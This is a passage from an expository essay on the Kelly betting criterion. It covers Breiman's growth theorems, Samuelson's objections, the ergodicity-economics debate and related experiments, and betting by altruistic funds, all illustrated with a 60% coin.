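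Breiman's result on waiting times gives a more useful guarantee over moderate distances. Suppose the bettors want to multiply their wealth by 100, which means adding 4.605 to its logarithm. No strategy can add more than 0.0201 a round on average, so none can reach the goal in fewer than 229 rounds on average. The Kelly bettor achieves exactly that rate but may overshoot the goal on the last win by up to ln 1.2, or nine rounds of growth. The Kelly bettor's average wait is therefore at most 238 rounds, while a bettor who stakes 10% takes at least 306 on average.

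The same allowance of nine rounds applies to every goal on this coin. As the goal moves further away, a rival's expected extra wait approaches the sum of its shortfalls divided by the maximum growth rate. That sum is infinite for any rival whose strategy is essentially different. To prove this limit, Breiman had to assume that the possible changes in log wealth are not all whole multiples of one number, because otherwise the overshoot would depend on where the goal lies between two steps. Common games with rational odds and probabilities usually meet this condition, and every even-money coin with a rational probability of heads meets it. Zhitlukhin (2020) proves a counterpart in *Asymptotic minimization of expected time to reach a large wealth level* for a market in which the investors' demand sets the prices.

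For a nearby goal, the Kelly stake can be too large. Someone who needs only 10% more wealth can stake 10%, which reaches the goal if the coin lands heads and loses less than the Kelly stake if it lands tails. Breiman could not find the fastest strategy for every goal. He conjectured that it follows the Kelly rule until wealth passes some threshold and then stakes just enough to reach the goal with one win.

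### Can a rival beat Kelly more than half the time?

The common claim that no strategy beats the Kelly rule more than half the time is false as stated. The forum post *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* lists it among the rule's attractive properties. In a single round of the 60% coin, someone who stakes 30% has a 60% chance of finishing ahead of someone who stakes the Kelly fraction of 20%, because one head is enough. Over three rounds the chance is 65%, because two heads are enough.

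A rival who knows the Kelly bettor's stake can do much better. To get 1% ahead, the rival stakes 21.2% of its wealth on the first toss and, if it keeps losing, 23.0%, 27.9%, 42.0% and 95.7% on the next four. Each stake is just large enough for a win to produce the 1% lead. After the first heads, the rival copies the Kelly stake and keeps its lead forever. The plan fails only if the first five tosses are all tails, so it succeeds about 99% of the time. When it fails, the rival has about 3% of the Kelly bettor's wealth. This is consistent with Markov's inequality, which caps the chance of a 1% lead at 1/1.01, or just over 99%.

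The claim is a garbled version of a theorem. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover 2011, a reprint of a 1980 paper) analyses a game in which two investors start with one unit of capital each, and whoever has more money after a single round of investment wins. Before investing, each player may exchange the unit for a fair gamble, meaning any random amount that is never negative and averages at most one. The best strategy is to exchange it for an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, then invest that amount by the Kelly rule. No opponent beats this strategy more than half the time.

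This again follows from the bound on the expected ratio. Let U be the random amount with which the Kelly player starts, and let X be the opponent's final wealth divided by what one unit would have become under the Kelly rule. The opponent wins if X is larger than U. Since U is uniform between 0 and 2, the opponent wins with probability X/2 for a given X up to 2, and with probability one for any larger X. The opponent's overall chance of winning is therefore at most half the average of X, which is at most one half because that average is at most one.

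The 30% staker's advantage disappears against the randomized player. X is 1.083 after heads and 0.875 after tails, so the chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.542 + 0.4 × 0.4375, or exactly one half. The 1% plan does no better, because a small lead over the plain Kelly bettor helps little when the opponent's starting wealth could be anything up to 2.

This protection has a serious drawback for anyone who cares about more than winning the contest. The random start lowers the expected logarithm of wealth by 0.307, equal to about 15 rounds of growth on the 60% coin, and leaves a 5% chance of starting with less than a tenth of the original capital.

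*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) extends the result to any number of rounds and to any score that never falls as the ratio of a player's wealth to the opponent's rises. The best gamble on the starting capital depends on the score, but the best portfolio is always the Kelly one. One of the paper's scores is a player's share of the two players' combined wealth, and with that score the Kelly player does not need to randomize. If X is the ratio of the opponent's wealth to the Kelly player's, the opponent's share is X/(1 + X). This is a concave function of X, so the average share cannot exceed one half when X averages at most one. On the 60% coin, the 30% staker wins a one-round contest against the Kelly player 60% of the time but gets an average share of only 49.9%.

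### Average wealth, deadlines and losses

A Kelly bettor's wealth can grow without limit relative to a rival's and still be far smaller on average, as it is against the all-in bettor. The expected ratio in the proof doesn't show this lower average, because it takes the ratio of the two bettors' wealth on each sequence of tosses before averaging. Breiman's theorems do not settle whether a bettor should give up the higher average for a near-certain lead.

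A deadline can also make the Kelly rule a poor choice. Breiman calculated the highest possible chance of reaching a target within a fixed number of rounds. For doubling one's money on the 60% coin within ten rounds, that chance is 73%, but the Kelly bettor has doubled their money by the end of the tenth round only 17% of the time. The best plan ends with either exactly twice the starting wealth or nothing, so it carries a 27% chance of ruin. With 100 rounds, the chances of doubling are 98% under the best plan and 76% under the Kelly rule. Breiman proved that this gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the target.

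The Kelly bettor can suffer severe losses along the way, but the ratio argument limits their probability. Algoet and Cover note that a rival's chance of ever leading the Kelly bettor by more than a factor of λ is at most 1/λ. Otherwise the rival could lock in that lead by copying the Kelly bets from then on, and the expected ratio of its wealth to the Kelly bettor's would exceed one. Someone who never bets is also a rival, and leads by a factor of ten if the Kelly bettor's wealth falls to a tenth of its starting value, so the chance of such a fall is at most 10%. Unlike Thorp's formula for continuous prices, this bound holds even when prices jump.

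The bound applies only to losses measured from the start. In an endless game, long runs of tails keep coming, often just after wealth reaches a new high. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, call the rule very risky in the short term and give the example of an even-money bet that wins 99% of the time. The Kelly stake is 98% of wealth, so a single loss leaves the bettor with a fiftieth of the bankroll. The chance of at least one such loss in 100 rounds is 63%, though six straight wins would recover it.

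## Samuelson's objection and the replies to it

Paul Samuelson argued for more than forty years that the Kelly bettor's near-certain lead did not give people with other attitudes to risk a reason to adopt the rule. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) says this criticism is partly why most finance academics and professionals do not recommend Kelly strategies. He recalls that Fidelity, a large investment firm, asked him in 2011 to explain the objections.

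### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

In his 1963 article *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One declined because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would take 100 such bets because the law of large numbers made him virtually sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, since he would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer of the 100 tosses, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

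Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility must refuse a series of bets if he would refuse a single one at every level of wealth the series might bring him to. The last bet would lower his expected utility, however much he had by then. The same is true of the bet before it, and so on back to the first, so the whole series is worse than not playing.

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion, which accepts or refuses a given dollar bet regardless of how rich it is, meets this condition. If its utility function is −e^(−0.005w), one toss is as bad as a certain loss of $1.65. A hundred tosses are as bad as a certain loss of $165, although they gain $5,000 on average, because the very rare results in which the agent loses thousands of dollars outweigh all the others.

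Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. If the colleague had asked for 100 bets that each won $2 or lost $1, the same agent would have valued them at about $49, close to their average gain of $50. Similarly, an insurance company makes each of its owners safer by dividing the risk of the ships it insures among more owners, but insuring more ships with the same owners increases the most they can lose.

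In a footnote, Samuelson warned that the theorem may not hold if single bets become acceptable at higher levels of wealth, as they do with constant relative risk aversion. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that in that case a person still needs more wealth to accept a longer series. With a relative risk aversion of 2, they need $401 to accept one toss and $1,103 to accept eleven. Other economists have described people who refuse one bet but would accept a long enough series. Whelan notes that the general version of this result requires a limit on how bad losses can be, which rules out anyone with a relative risk aversion of 1 or more.

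The colleague's reasoning resembles a rule that always picks the option more likely to leave one better off. People often defend the Kelly rule in the same way. Samuelson objected that the first rule ignores the amounts at stake, so following it means accepting a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. It can also lead to circular choices. Suppose option X wins $1 with a probability of 51% and otherwise loses $100, Y does nothing, and Z loses $1 with a probability of 51% and otherwise wins $100. X is more likely than not to beat Y, and Y is more likely than not to beat Z, but Z beats X 74% of the time if the two are independent.

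Such circles disappear when one compares fixed stakes over a long enough run, because the probability that the stake with the higher growth rate is ahead approaches one, but this does not answer the objection about amounts.

### Why more rounds do not change the best stake

The lunch bet involved fixed sums. For an agent that stakes a share of its wealth, the effect of the horizon follows from a short calculation. An agent with a constant relative risk aversion of γ, other than 1, has the utility function w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). Wealth after n rounds is a product of independent factors, so expected utility is a product too. On the 60% coin, with a starting wealth of 1, it is

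[0.6 × (1 + f)^(1−γ) + 0.4 × (1 − f)^(1−γ)]^n / (1 − γ).

The number of rounds appears only as an exponent, so the stake that is best for one round is also best for ten or a million. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/γ).

For γ = 0.5, 1 and 2, this gives the familiar stakes of about 38%, 20% and 10%.

Varying the stake from round to round does not help either. The best share in the last round is the same at every level of wealth, so the agent values the wealth it brings into that round by the same utility function, apart from a constant, and faces the same problem one round earlier. Ziemba credits this result to papers by Jan Mossin in 1968 and Samuelson in 1969.

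The table shows, for each agent and stake, the guaranteed final wealth that the agent would find as good as 100 rounds of betting with a starting wealth of 1.

| Relative risk aversion | Stake 10% | Stake 20% | Stake 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.0003 |

For the agent with a relative risk aversion of 2, switching from its own stake to the Kelly stake is as bad as losing 1% of its wealth if there is one round, and 64% if there are 100. More rounds make the Kelly stake worse for this agent, even though they make that stake more likely to finish ahead.

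This agent is indifferent between not betting and betting the Kelly stake for any number of rounds, because its utility is −1/w and the average of 1/w under the Kelly rule stays at exactly one. This average is the expected ratio in Breiman's proof when the rival never bets. After 100 rounds, the 2.7% of sequences with 50 heads or fewer account for 54% of it. In a longer game, such sequences are rarer but their losses are larger, and the two effects cancel. For the agent with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, rare winning sequences have a similar influence in the other direction.

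Samuelson made the same point in letters to Ziemba between 2006 and 2008. In his example, three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, have relative risk aversions of 0.5, 1 and 2. They can hold cash or a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, with equal probability. Tom puts all his money into the stock, Dick half and Harriet two-ninths, whatever the horizon. Samuelson conceded that Dick's chance of beating either of the others approaches one as the horizon lengthens. But he wrote that if Dick persuaded Harriet to copy him, she would in effect discard a measurable part of her wealth, and repeating the investment would not erase that loss.

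Ziemba answers that Tom is overbetting and will eventually go bankrupt. The bankruptcy claim is wrong for the stock in the example. One quadrupling cancels one fall to a quarter, so Tom's growth rate is zero and his wealth swings ever more widely in both directions.

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) also considers agents whose utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, such as u(w) = w/(1 + w). On the 60% coin, any fixed stake between zero and about 39% makes wealth grow without limit, so expected utility approaches its maximum of 1. The Kelly stake may be the best of these fixed stakes for such an agent, but the others do equally well in the limit. The best strategy overall changes with wealth, and usually stakes more than the Kelly rule when the agent is poor and less when it is rich.

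The investment horizon can matter if the rounds are not independent. *Investment Horizon* notes that the best portfolio depends on the holding period if risk does not grow in proportion to it, for example because bad years tend to precede good ones. Some studies of American returns support holding more shares over long periods for this reason, though the international evidence is more mixed. An investor who does so is relying on a pattern in returns rather than on the law of large numbers.

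### The lognormal shortcut

*Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* (Merton and Samuelson, 1974) exposed an error in a more technical argument for judging strategies by the logarithm of wealth. The argument starts from the central limit theorem. After many rounds, the logarithm of wealth is close to normally distributed, so wealth is close to lognormal. A lognormal distribution has only two parameters, the mean and the variance of the logarithm, but it does not follow that every long-run investor can rank strategies by these two numbers.

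The coin shows how badly the shortcut can fail. If wealth were exactly lognormal, an agent with a relative risk aversion of γ would value each round as highly as a guaranteed multiplication of its wealth by

exp(g + (1 − γ)s²/2),

where g is the growth rate and s² is the variance of the change in log wealth per round. For an agent with γ = 0.5 that stakes 20%, the formula gives 1.0305, very close to the true value of 1.0303. At a stake of 99%, it gives 1.29, while the true value is 0.79. The formula would have this agent stake nearly everything instead of 38%. It also gives an impossible result, because average wealth at a 99% stake grows by a factor of only 1.198 a round, and no risk-averse agent values a gamble above its average.

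The normal approximation is accurate for typical results, but expected utility can depend on rare ones. The fitted normal curve even gives some probability to results better than winning every toss. Over more rounds, that probability shrinks, but these impossible fortunes grow fast enough to offset it. Merton and Samuelson call the mistake a mishandling of double limits. The correct order is to calculate expected utility for n rounds and then let n grow, rather than replace the distribution with its limit first.

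The two-number method remains useful when each bet carries little risk, as Samuelson himself had shown in 1970.

### The case for growth

Henry Latané brought the logarithmic criterion to finance independently of Kelly and recommended it for its long-run properties. The economist Mike Stutzer told Ziemba that Samuelson was probably attacking a claim in Latané's 1959 article, perhaps in a footnote, and that later readers wrongly applied the criticism to sound results about growth. Samuelson's calculations refute the claim that the Kelly rule maximizes everyone's expected utility over a long enough horizon, but they do not contradict Breiman's theorems.

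Nils Hakansson, another early advocate, showed that a log investor never has to plan ahead, even if returns depend on the past. Investors with other constant levels of relative risk aversion can generally avoid planning ahead only when returns are independent. This makes the Kelly rule simpler to follow, but that matters only to someone willing to accept its risks.

According to *Higher Return, Lower Risk*, investors with a wide range of long-run goals, from risk neutrality to infinite risk aversion, should use one of a very small set of utility functions in the early periods, when those goals are distant. These functions all have constant relative risk aversion. For example, an investor with the utility function −1/(w + 100) has a relative risk aversion of almost exactly 2 when wealth is in the millions, because the 100 hardly matters. A long horizon can therefore simplify an investor's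 problem without leading to the Kelly stake.

Thorp argues that maximizing expected wealth leads to almost certain ruin, while minimizing the chance of ruin means making the smallest bets allowed, which also minimizes the expected gain. This suggests a strategy in between, and Thorp favours the Kelly rule for its long-run properties. The argument is good against staking everything, but it does not single out the Kelly stake of 20% on the 60% coin, because stakes of 10% and 38% also avoid ruin and make wealth grow without limit.

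Ziemba and MacLean say that nobody should stake more than the Kelly amount, because a larger stake lowers both growth and security. They measure security by the chance of reaching a high goal before falling to a low level. A cautious investor has good reason to accept this limit, and anyone with a relative risk aversion of 1 or more already stays within it. But average wealth keeps rising as the stake grows past the Kelly amount, and Tom cares enough about very large fortunes to accept less growth and security for a chance at one. The argument considers only growth and security, so it does not show that he is mistaken.

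Harry Markowitz defended a more modest claim in *Investment for the Long Run* (1976) and in later work that Ziemba quotes. He thought it reasonable to say that portfolio P does better than portfolio Q in the long run if, with probability one, there comes a time after which P is always worth more. He added that this need not lead an investor with a finite life and imminent spending needs to choose P. The definition also doesn't specify when the permanent lead begins, and *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be very long for risky business ventures.

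In a 1993 paper, *A preference foundation for log mean–variance criteria in portfolio choice problems*, Luenberger (2011) tries to justify growth as an aim. His investor has preferences over infinite sequences of wealth levels rather than over wealth at a given date. In the simplest case, as Ziemba explains it, changing any finite number of terms makes no difference to the investor. When rounds are independent and identically distributed, events that no finite number of rounds can affect have a probability of either zero or one. There is then no uncertainty to average over, and the investor can rank strategies by their growth rates.

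Luenberger also considers investors who first subtract the growth trend and then care about the fluctuations around it. They trade the mean of the log return against its variance. This gives the two-number method a basis that does not rely on the lognormal shortcut. It also answers Merton and Samuelson's objection that a limit of expected utilities is not an expected utility, because Luenberger's preferences do not need to take that form.

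Luenberger shows that the Kelly rule is right for an investor who ignores any finite number of rounds. These preferences are unusual, since such an investor does not mind what happens in the first million rounds. A person who plans to spend the money at 65 has different preferences.

### Seven hundred favourable bets

Ziemba agrees with Samuelson that no run is long enough to guarantee a good result, and illustrates this with a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. In each of 1,000 trials, an investor starts with wealth of 1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with an edge of 14%. The computer picks each bet from five types, which range from a 57% chance of winning at even money to a 19% chance at 5 to 1. The corresponding Kelly stakes range from 14% of wealth down to 2.8%.

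| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Highest final wealth | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Trials that ended above 500 | 916 | 990 |
| Trials that ended above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Trials that ended above 10,000 | 598 | 480 |
| Trials that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The unluckiest Kelly bettor lost more than 98% of the starting money, despite never borrowing and making only favourable bets. About one in eight Kelly bettors finished with no profit, compared with about one in 22 half-Kelly bettors.

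The middle results in the table fit the design, which implies a Kelly median of about 16,900, but the highest are too low. With these bets, the true mean for a Kelly bettor is about 311,000, and about 8% of trials should end above the reported maximum of 483,883. Ziemba also reports a later run of 2,000 trials, in which the highest result was about 319 million and the mean was 524,195. The original simulation therefore understates the large fortunes that make the Kelly rule attractive to some investors.

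The simulation cannot show which column is better, because agents with different tastes rank the same results differently. To a log investor, the Kelly bets are worth a guaranteed 16,900 and the half-Kelly bets about 8,400. To Harriet, whose relative risk aversion is 2, half Kelly is worth a guaranteed sum of about 4,060 and full Kelly is worth 1,000, exactly what she started with. She would be as happy to turn down all 700 bets as to make them at full Kelly, although each has a 14% edge and the typical result is a seventeenfold gain.

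### What stays fixed as the horizon grows

Much of the dispute comes from an assumption, identified by Markowitz, about what stays fixed as the game gets longer. If the investor's utility function for final wealth stays fixed, the expected utility of the Kelly rule does not even approach the best available. The Kelly rule is optimal in the limit if the utility function for the achieved growth rate stays fixed instead.

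Both statements are correct, and an example shows how they are compatible. Suppose an investor starts with wealth of 1 and has utility −e^(−G) for every number of rounds n, where G is the growth rate actually achieved over those rounds. Since G = (ln w)/n, where w is final wealth, this utility equals −w^(−1/n), which has a relative risk aversion of 1 + 1/n. The best stake on the 60% coin is then 10% for one round, 18% for ten and 19.8% for 100. The investor moves towards the Kelly stake because the utility function for final wealth changes with the horizon.

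The choice between the two assumptions depends on what the investor wants. Someone saving for retirement presumably cares about the final sum, while a fund manager whose clients compare annual returns may care more about the rate. Samuelson considered a similar criterion in 1971, the expected average compound return, and called it arbitrary.

Fixed preferences over final wealth can also lead to strange choices. Fight Finance's *Coin flip games*, a set of teaching notes, describes a gamble from Samuelson's 1971 paper that returns $2.70 or $0.30 for each dollar, with equal probability. Suppose an investor must put everything into either this gamble or cash in each round. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the investor values each gamble as highly as a guaranteed gain of 20%, and so accepts it every time. But typical wealth shrinks by 10% a round, and the chance of being ahead after 1,000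 rounds is about 1 in 750.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) shows that this dependence on rare events is general. (This is Larry Samuelson, not Paul.) Over a long horizon, an investor with constant relative risk aversion holds the Kelly portfolio for distorted probabilities. On the 60% coin, an agent with a relative risk aversion of 2 bets as a Kelly bettor would on a 55% coin, and one with 0.5 bets as if the coin landed heads 69.2% of the time. Both know the true odds, but they bet this way because sequences with those frequencies of heads contribute most to their expected utility. Such sequences can be very unlikely. In 1,050 tosses, a 60% coin has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of landing heads at least 69.2% of the time.

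Eden and colleagues show that, over a long enough horizon, such an investor would not give up any fixed part of the growth rate, however small, to learn in advance how often each outcome will occur. A forecast of about 60% heads would lead the agent with a relative risk aversion of 2 to stake 20% instead of 10%, and its wealth would typically grow faster. But its expected utility depends mainly on the sequences with about 55% heads, for which 10% is already the right stake.

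A defender of the Kelly rule can see this as a reason to doubt that expected utility is a sensible guide over very long horizons. A follower of Samuelson can reply that the utility function already describes how much the investor cares about each outcome, so leaving out the unlikely ones would misrepresent the investor's preferences. Eden and colleagues ask whether maximizing expected utility is rational in such cases, but do not take a side. Longer simulations cannot answer that question, because both sides already agree on the probabilities.

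## Can growth be the right aim without a utility function?

Samuelson's objection assumes that an agent has a utility function for final wealth. Proponents of ergodicity economics, a research programme founded by the physicist Peters, deny that the agent needs one. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters (2019) argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists ask which averages matter to a single person. Expected utility is an average over everything that might happen, but a person lives through only one sequence of events, so Peters proposes averaging over time along that sequence.

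Peters and Murray Gell-Mann set out the method in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. They call a quantity ergodic if its expected value is the same in every round and its average over one long history almost surely converges to that value. For the bettor who stakes 20% on the 60% coin, wealth is not ergodic, because its expected value rises by 4% a round. The gain in money is not ergodic either, because its expected value rises from 0.04 units in the first round to about 1.9 in the hundredth. But the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, and its expected value and long-run average both equal the growth rate of 0.0201. Peters and Gell-Mann would have the bettor maximize this rate, which gives the Kelly stake.

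When Kelly's gambler can bet only a dollar a week, his gain in money is ergodic, meaning that its average over time converges to its expected value. Under the rule, he should therefore maximize expected money, which makes him risk-neutral. If he can reinvest his winnings, the same rule has him act on logarithmic utility, though his tastes haven't changed, because the rule uses the way wealth evolves in place of a utility function.

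The programme's standard example is a fair coin that raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but someone who bets everything every round loses about 5% a round in the long run. Someone who bets a quarter of their wealth each time gains 0.6% a round instead. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), by Peters and Adamou, describes an agent whose expected utility rises by 5% a round while the utility that any one gambler experiences eventually falls by about 5% a round.

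Peters and Gell-Mann accept ordinary averages for large groups that pool their resources. They also admit that their method offers little insight into a gamble with nothing after it, such as a coin toss just before the player dies.

### What the method leaves to choice

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, and it applies to one person who chooses once. Its best-known justifications rest on conditions for consistent choice, not on averages over time or over people. The theory also handles repeated bets, since Samuelson's investors apply their utility functions to wealth after the last round.

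In the forum post *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*, Abram Demski calls the method ad hoc. He wants a proof that there is one correct quantity to average over time, but sees a creative choice of something that happens to have a stable average. The definition does leave that choice open. If a bettor always stakes 90% on the 60% coin, the percentage return on wealth is ergodic too, because its expected value is 18% in every round and its average along a single history settles at 18%. Yet typical wealth shrinks by about 41% a round.

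The average log return describes what happens to the money in a typical history, while the average percentage return does not. This is a good reason for anyone who cares about typical results to use log returns, but caring about typical results is itself a preference. In a comment on *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, Demski writes that most arguments from repeated bets rely on this preference, and that a strict expected-utility maximizer would reject them at that step. Another commenter suggests that symmetry might justify the logarithm, because if the order of the bets doesn't matter, preferences should depend on a sum with one term for each bet. But any function of final wealth, including Tom's and Harriet's utility functions, depends on the sum of the log returns, so symmetry alone cannot settle the dispute.

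Doctor and colleagues also offer a counterexample. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent at the end. Each round, process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99% and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. B ends with $10 million 99.97% of the time, but A has the higher growth rate, because it lowers the base-10 logarithm of wealth by 3 a round and B lowers it by about 19 on average.

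Peters could answer that a time average means little over three rounds. The disaster in B happens about once in 10,000 rounds, and over a long enough history A does leave more. But if the theory applies only in the long run, it can't guide someone who has three rounds to play. The example is equally awkward for anyone who takes logarithmic utility literally, because an agent with that utility would also choose A.

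Saving and spending pose a more practical problem. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares standard theory with the growth rule on a choice between shares and cash. They give the same answer if the investor's relative risk aversion is 1. The paper then describes someone who earns, saves and spends over three stages of life. Standard theory can solve this problem once the person's tastes are specified, but the growth rule cannot. People who literally maximized the growth of their wealth would never spend any of it.

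Toda goes too far when he calls the programme pseudoscience because it makes so few testable predictions. He concedes that its formula for the share portfolio is testable, and a theory that fixes risk aversion at 1 is easier to refute than one that lets it differ from person to person.

### Experiments with additive and compounding gambles

Ergodicity economics predicts that people act as if their relative risk aversion were 0 when gambles add or subtract fixed sums, and 1 when gambles multiply their wealth. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen.

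Each participant came on two days and began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched nine images change their balance. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other each multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. The participants then made 312 choices between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the outcomes at random and applied them to the balance.

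The estimates of risk aversion were 0.15 for additive gambles and 1.15 for compounding ones. The raw choices matched the theory less closely. Agents with linear and logarithmic utility would have chosen differently on only 25 of the 312 choices each day. On those, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time when gambles compounded, as predicted, but split almost evenly when gambles were additive, although the theory predicted they would favour the linear option.

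Doctor and colleagues criticized an early version of the study for treating the result of each choice as if participants received it immediately. The participants received only the final payout, so utility should apply to that. Compounded results are also harder to work out, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds are unclear to them, which could explain the extra caution.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, addressed several of these problems in a preregistered replication with 58 people. Participants could see their balance change after each of 160 choices per condition. Their performance payout, about $75 on average, was proportional to the final balance. The group estimates were 0.10 for additive gambles and 1.06 for compounding ones. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.46,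 but every participant was more cautious when gambles compounded. Individual differences persisted, as people who were relatively cautious in one condition tended to be so in the other. The two research teams overlap, and Peters is a co-author of the replication.

The two studies are strong evidence that people don't apply one fixed utility function to the balance after each choice. They are weaker evidence against expected utility applied to the final payout, which can predict a similar shift. Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility for the final balance, holds 1,000 points and counts on gaining another 3,000 from later choices. In the additive game, those 3,000 points cushion any loss, so the participant acts as if their relative risk aversion were 0.25. In the compounding game, later choices multiply whatever is left, so relative risk aversion stays at 1. An experiment could separate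 the two explanations by varying how many choices remain. Skjold and colleagues found the shift in both halves of the session, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the cushion could last until close to the end.

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed 81 people the actual numbers and asked them to make 80 choices. Apart from a few simple checks, each choice was between two bets with the same average result, one riskier than the other. Respondents who saw a running clock chose the safer bet more often than those who didn't when bets compounded, but not when bets were additive. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues take this as a sign that intuition favours growth. That is hard to judge, because only the six people with the highest final balances won prizes, which gave everyone a reason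 to gamble.

Haghani and Dewey's players, who had to choose their own stakes, did less well. Skjold and colleagues note that the players' average stake of 15% was fairly close to the Kelly share of 20%, though individual stakes varied widely. Varying the stake slows growth considerably. A steady 15% stake makes wealth grow by 1.9% a round, while alternating between nothing and 30%, which has the same average, gives only 0.7%. Haghani and Dewey found no sign that play improved during the half hour. Only five of the 61 players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did poorly. People may be able to tell which of two ready-made gambles is better for growth without knowing how much to bet.

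### An altruist who counts lives

Maximizing growth has the least appeal for an agent whose values are linear in resources. The usual example is an altruist for whom the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. If every life costs the same to save, the value of the altruist's fund is proportional to its size. On the 60% coin, this altruist should stake everything every round and accept a 99.4% chance of ruin over ten rounds.

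The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends choices of this kind in *On expected utility, part 2* (2022). He argues for taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one life for sure, even though the gamble will almost certainly fail.

One of his arguments builds the long shot out of ordinary bets. Suppose you are always indifferent between saving some number of people and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. Then saving one person for certain is as good as seven tosses in a row, which give a 1-in-128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so it must also be better than saving one for certain.

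Another argument starts with an urn of 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. It makes no difference to Bob, one of the 1,000, whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him. If people are reassigned one at a time in this way until each ball saves ten, any draw saves ten people for certain.

Carlsmith finally asks what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option rescues one at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each a 1% chance, so all of them would choose it. The same reasoning applies to the coin. Suppose a fund can save 1,000 people, picked at random from 1,024,000 who need help, which gives each about a 0.1% chance. If the fund first bets everything on the coin ten times, it has a 0.6% chance of being able to save all 1,024,000, so each person's chance rises to 0.6%.

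The coin-toss argument assumes that doubling the number saved always makes up for halving the probability, and the urn argument assumes that saving Bob is worth the same however many others survive with him. Someone who rejects these assumptions can refuse the gamble without being inconsistent. Carlsmith acknowledges that lives are an easy case, because they come in natural units, and that expected utility theory does not determine how much one thing is worth relative to another.

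A 2023 forum post, *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, argues that the two rules suit different kinds of problem, using the example of two friends, Alice and Bob, at a casino. One comment on the post objects to maximizing expected utility because Bob will always play one more round until he has lost everything. Each round raises his expected utility, but the policy as a whole is certain to leave him with nothing if he never runs out of time.

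The paradox depends on the game having no end. If Bob knows that the casino closes after ten rounds, staking everything each round gives him the highest average wealth. In an endless game, quitting after 11 rounds is better on average than quitting after ten, and 12 is better still, but never quitting almost surely leaves him with nothing. A linear agent therefore has a best plan for any fixed deadline but none for an endless game.

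Demski grants that someone could have preferences that justify staking everything. He thinks most people who consider that behaviour will find it unreasonable and should conclude that their utility is closer to logarithmic. He had also hoped to show that a long series of bets pushes almost any risk-averse agent towards the Kelly rule. He gave up when he learned of Mossin's result that agents with other constant levels of relative risk aversion keep to their own stakes however long the series is.

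### When an altruist should bet less

An altruist who values all lives equally should still be risk-averse about money, because the cheapest opportunities to save lives run out. If the number of lives saved grows with the square root of the budget, four times the money saves only twice as many people. The altruist then has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 and should stake 38% of the budget on the 60% coin. If each doubling of the budget saves the same number of extra people, the Kelly stake of 20% is right.

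A hard limit on useful spending can call for still smaller bets. A player in Haghani and Dewey's game, which has a $250 cap, is in a similar position to a fund that could usefully spend only ten times what it has. Betting a constant 10% to 20% of the bankroll gave an average payout of just under $240 in their simulations. Someone who stakes everything until reaching the cap needs four wins in a row, which happens 13% of the time, and gets about $32 on average.

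Other donors' bets can raise or lower the amount a donor should stake. A small donor can risk losing everything on a bet that no other donor is making, but should be careful about risks that others are also taking. Suppose the value of a cause's total funding is logarithmic and one donor supplies 1% of it. If the others hold cash, the best bet on the 60% coin is 20% of all the money, far more than this donor has, so the donor should stake everything. If the others already have 20% of their money on the same toss, the donor should stake 20% too. If they have 30% on it, the donor should not bet on heads at all.

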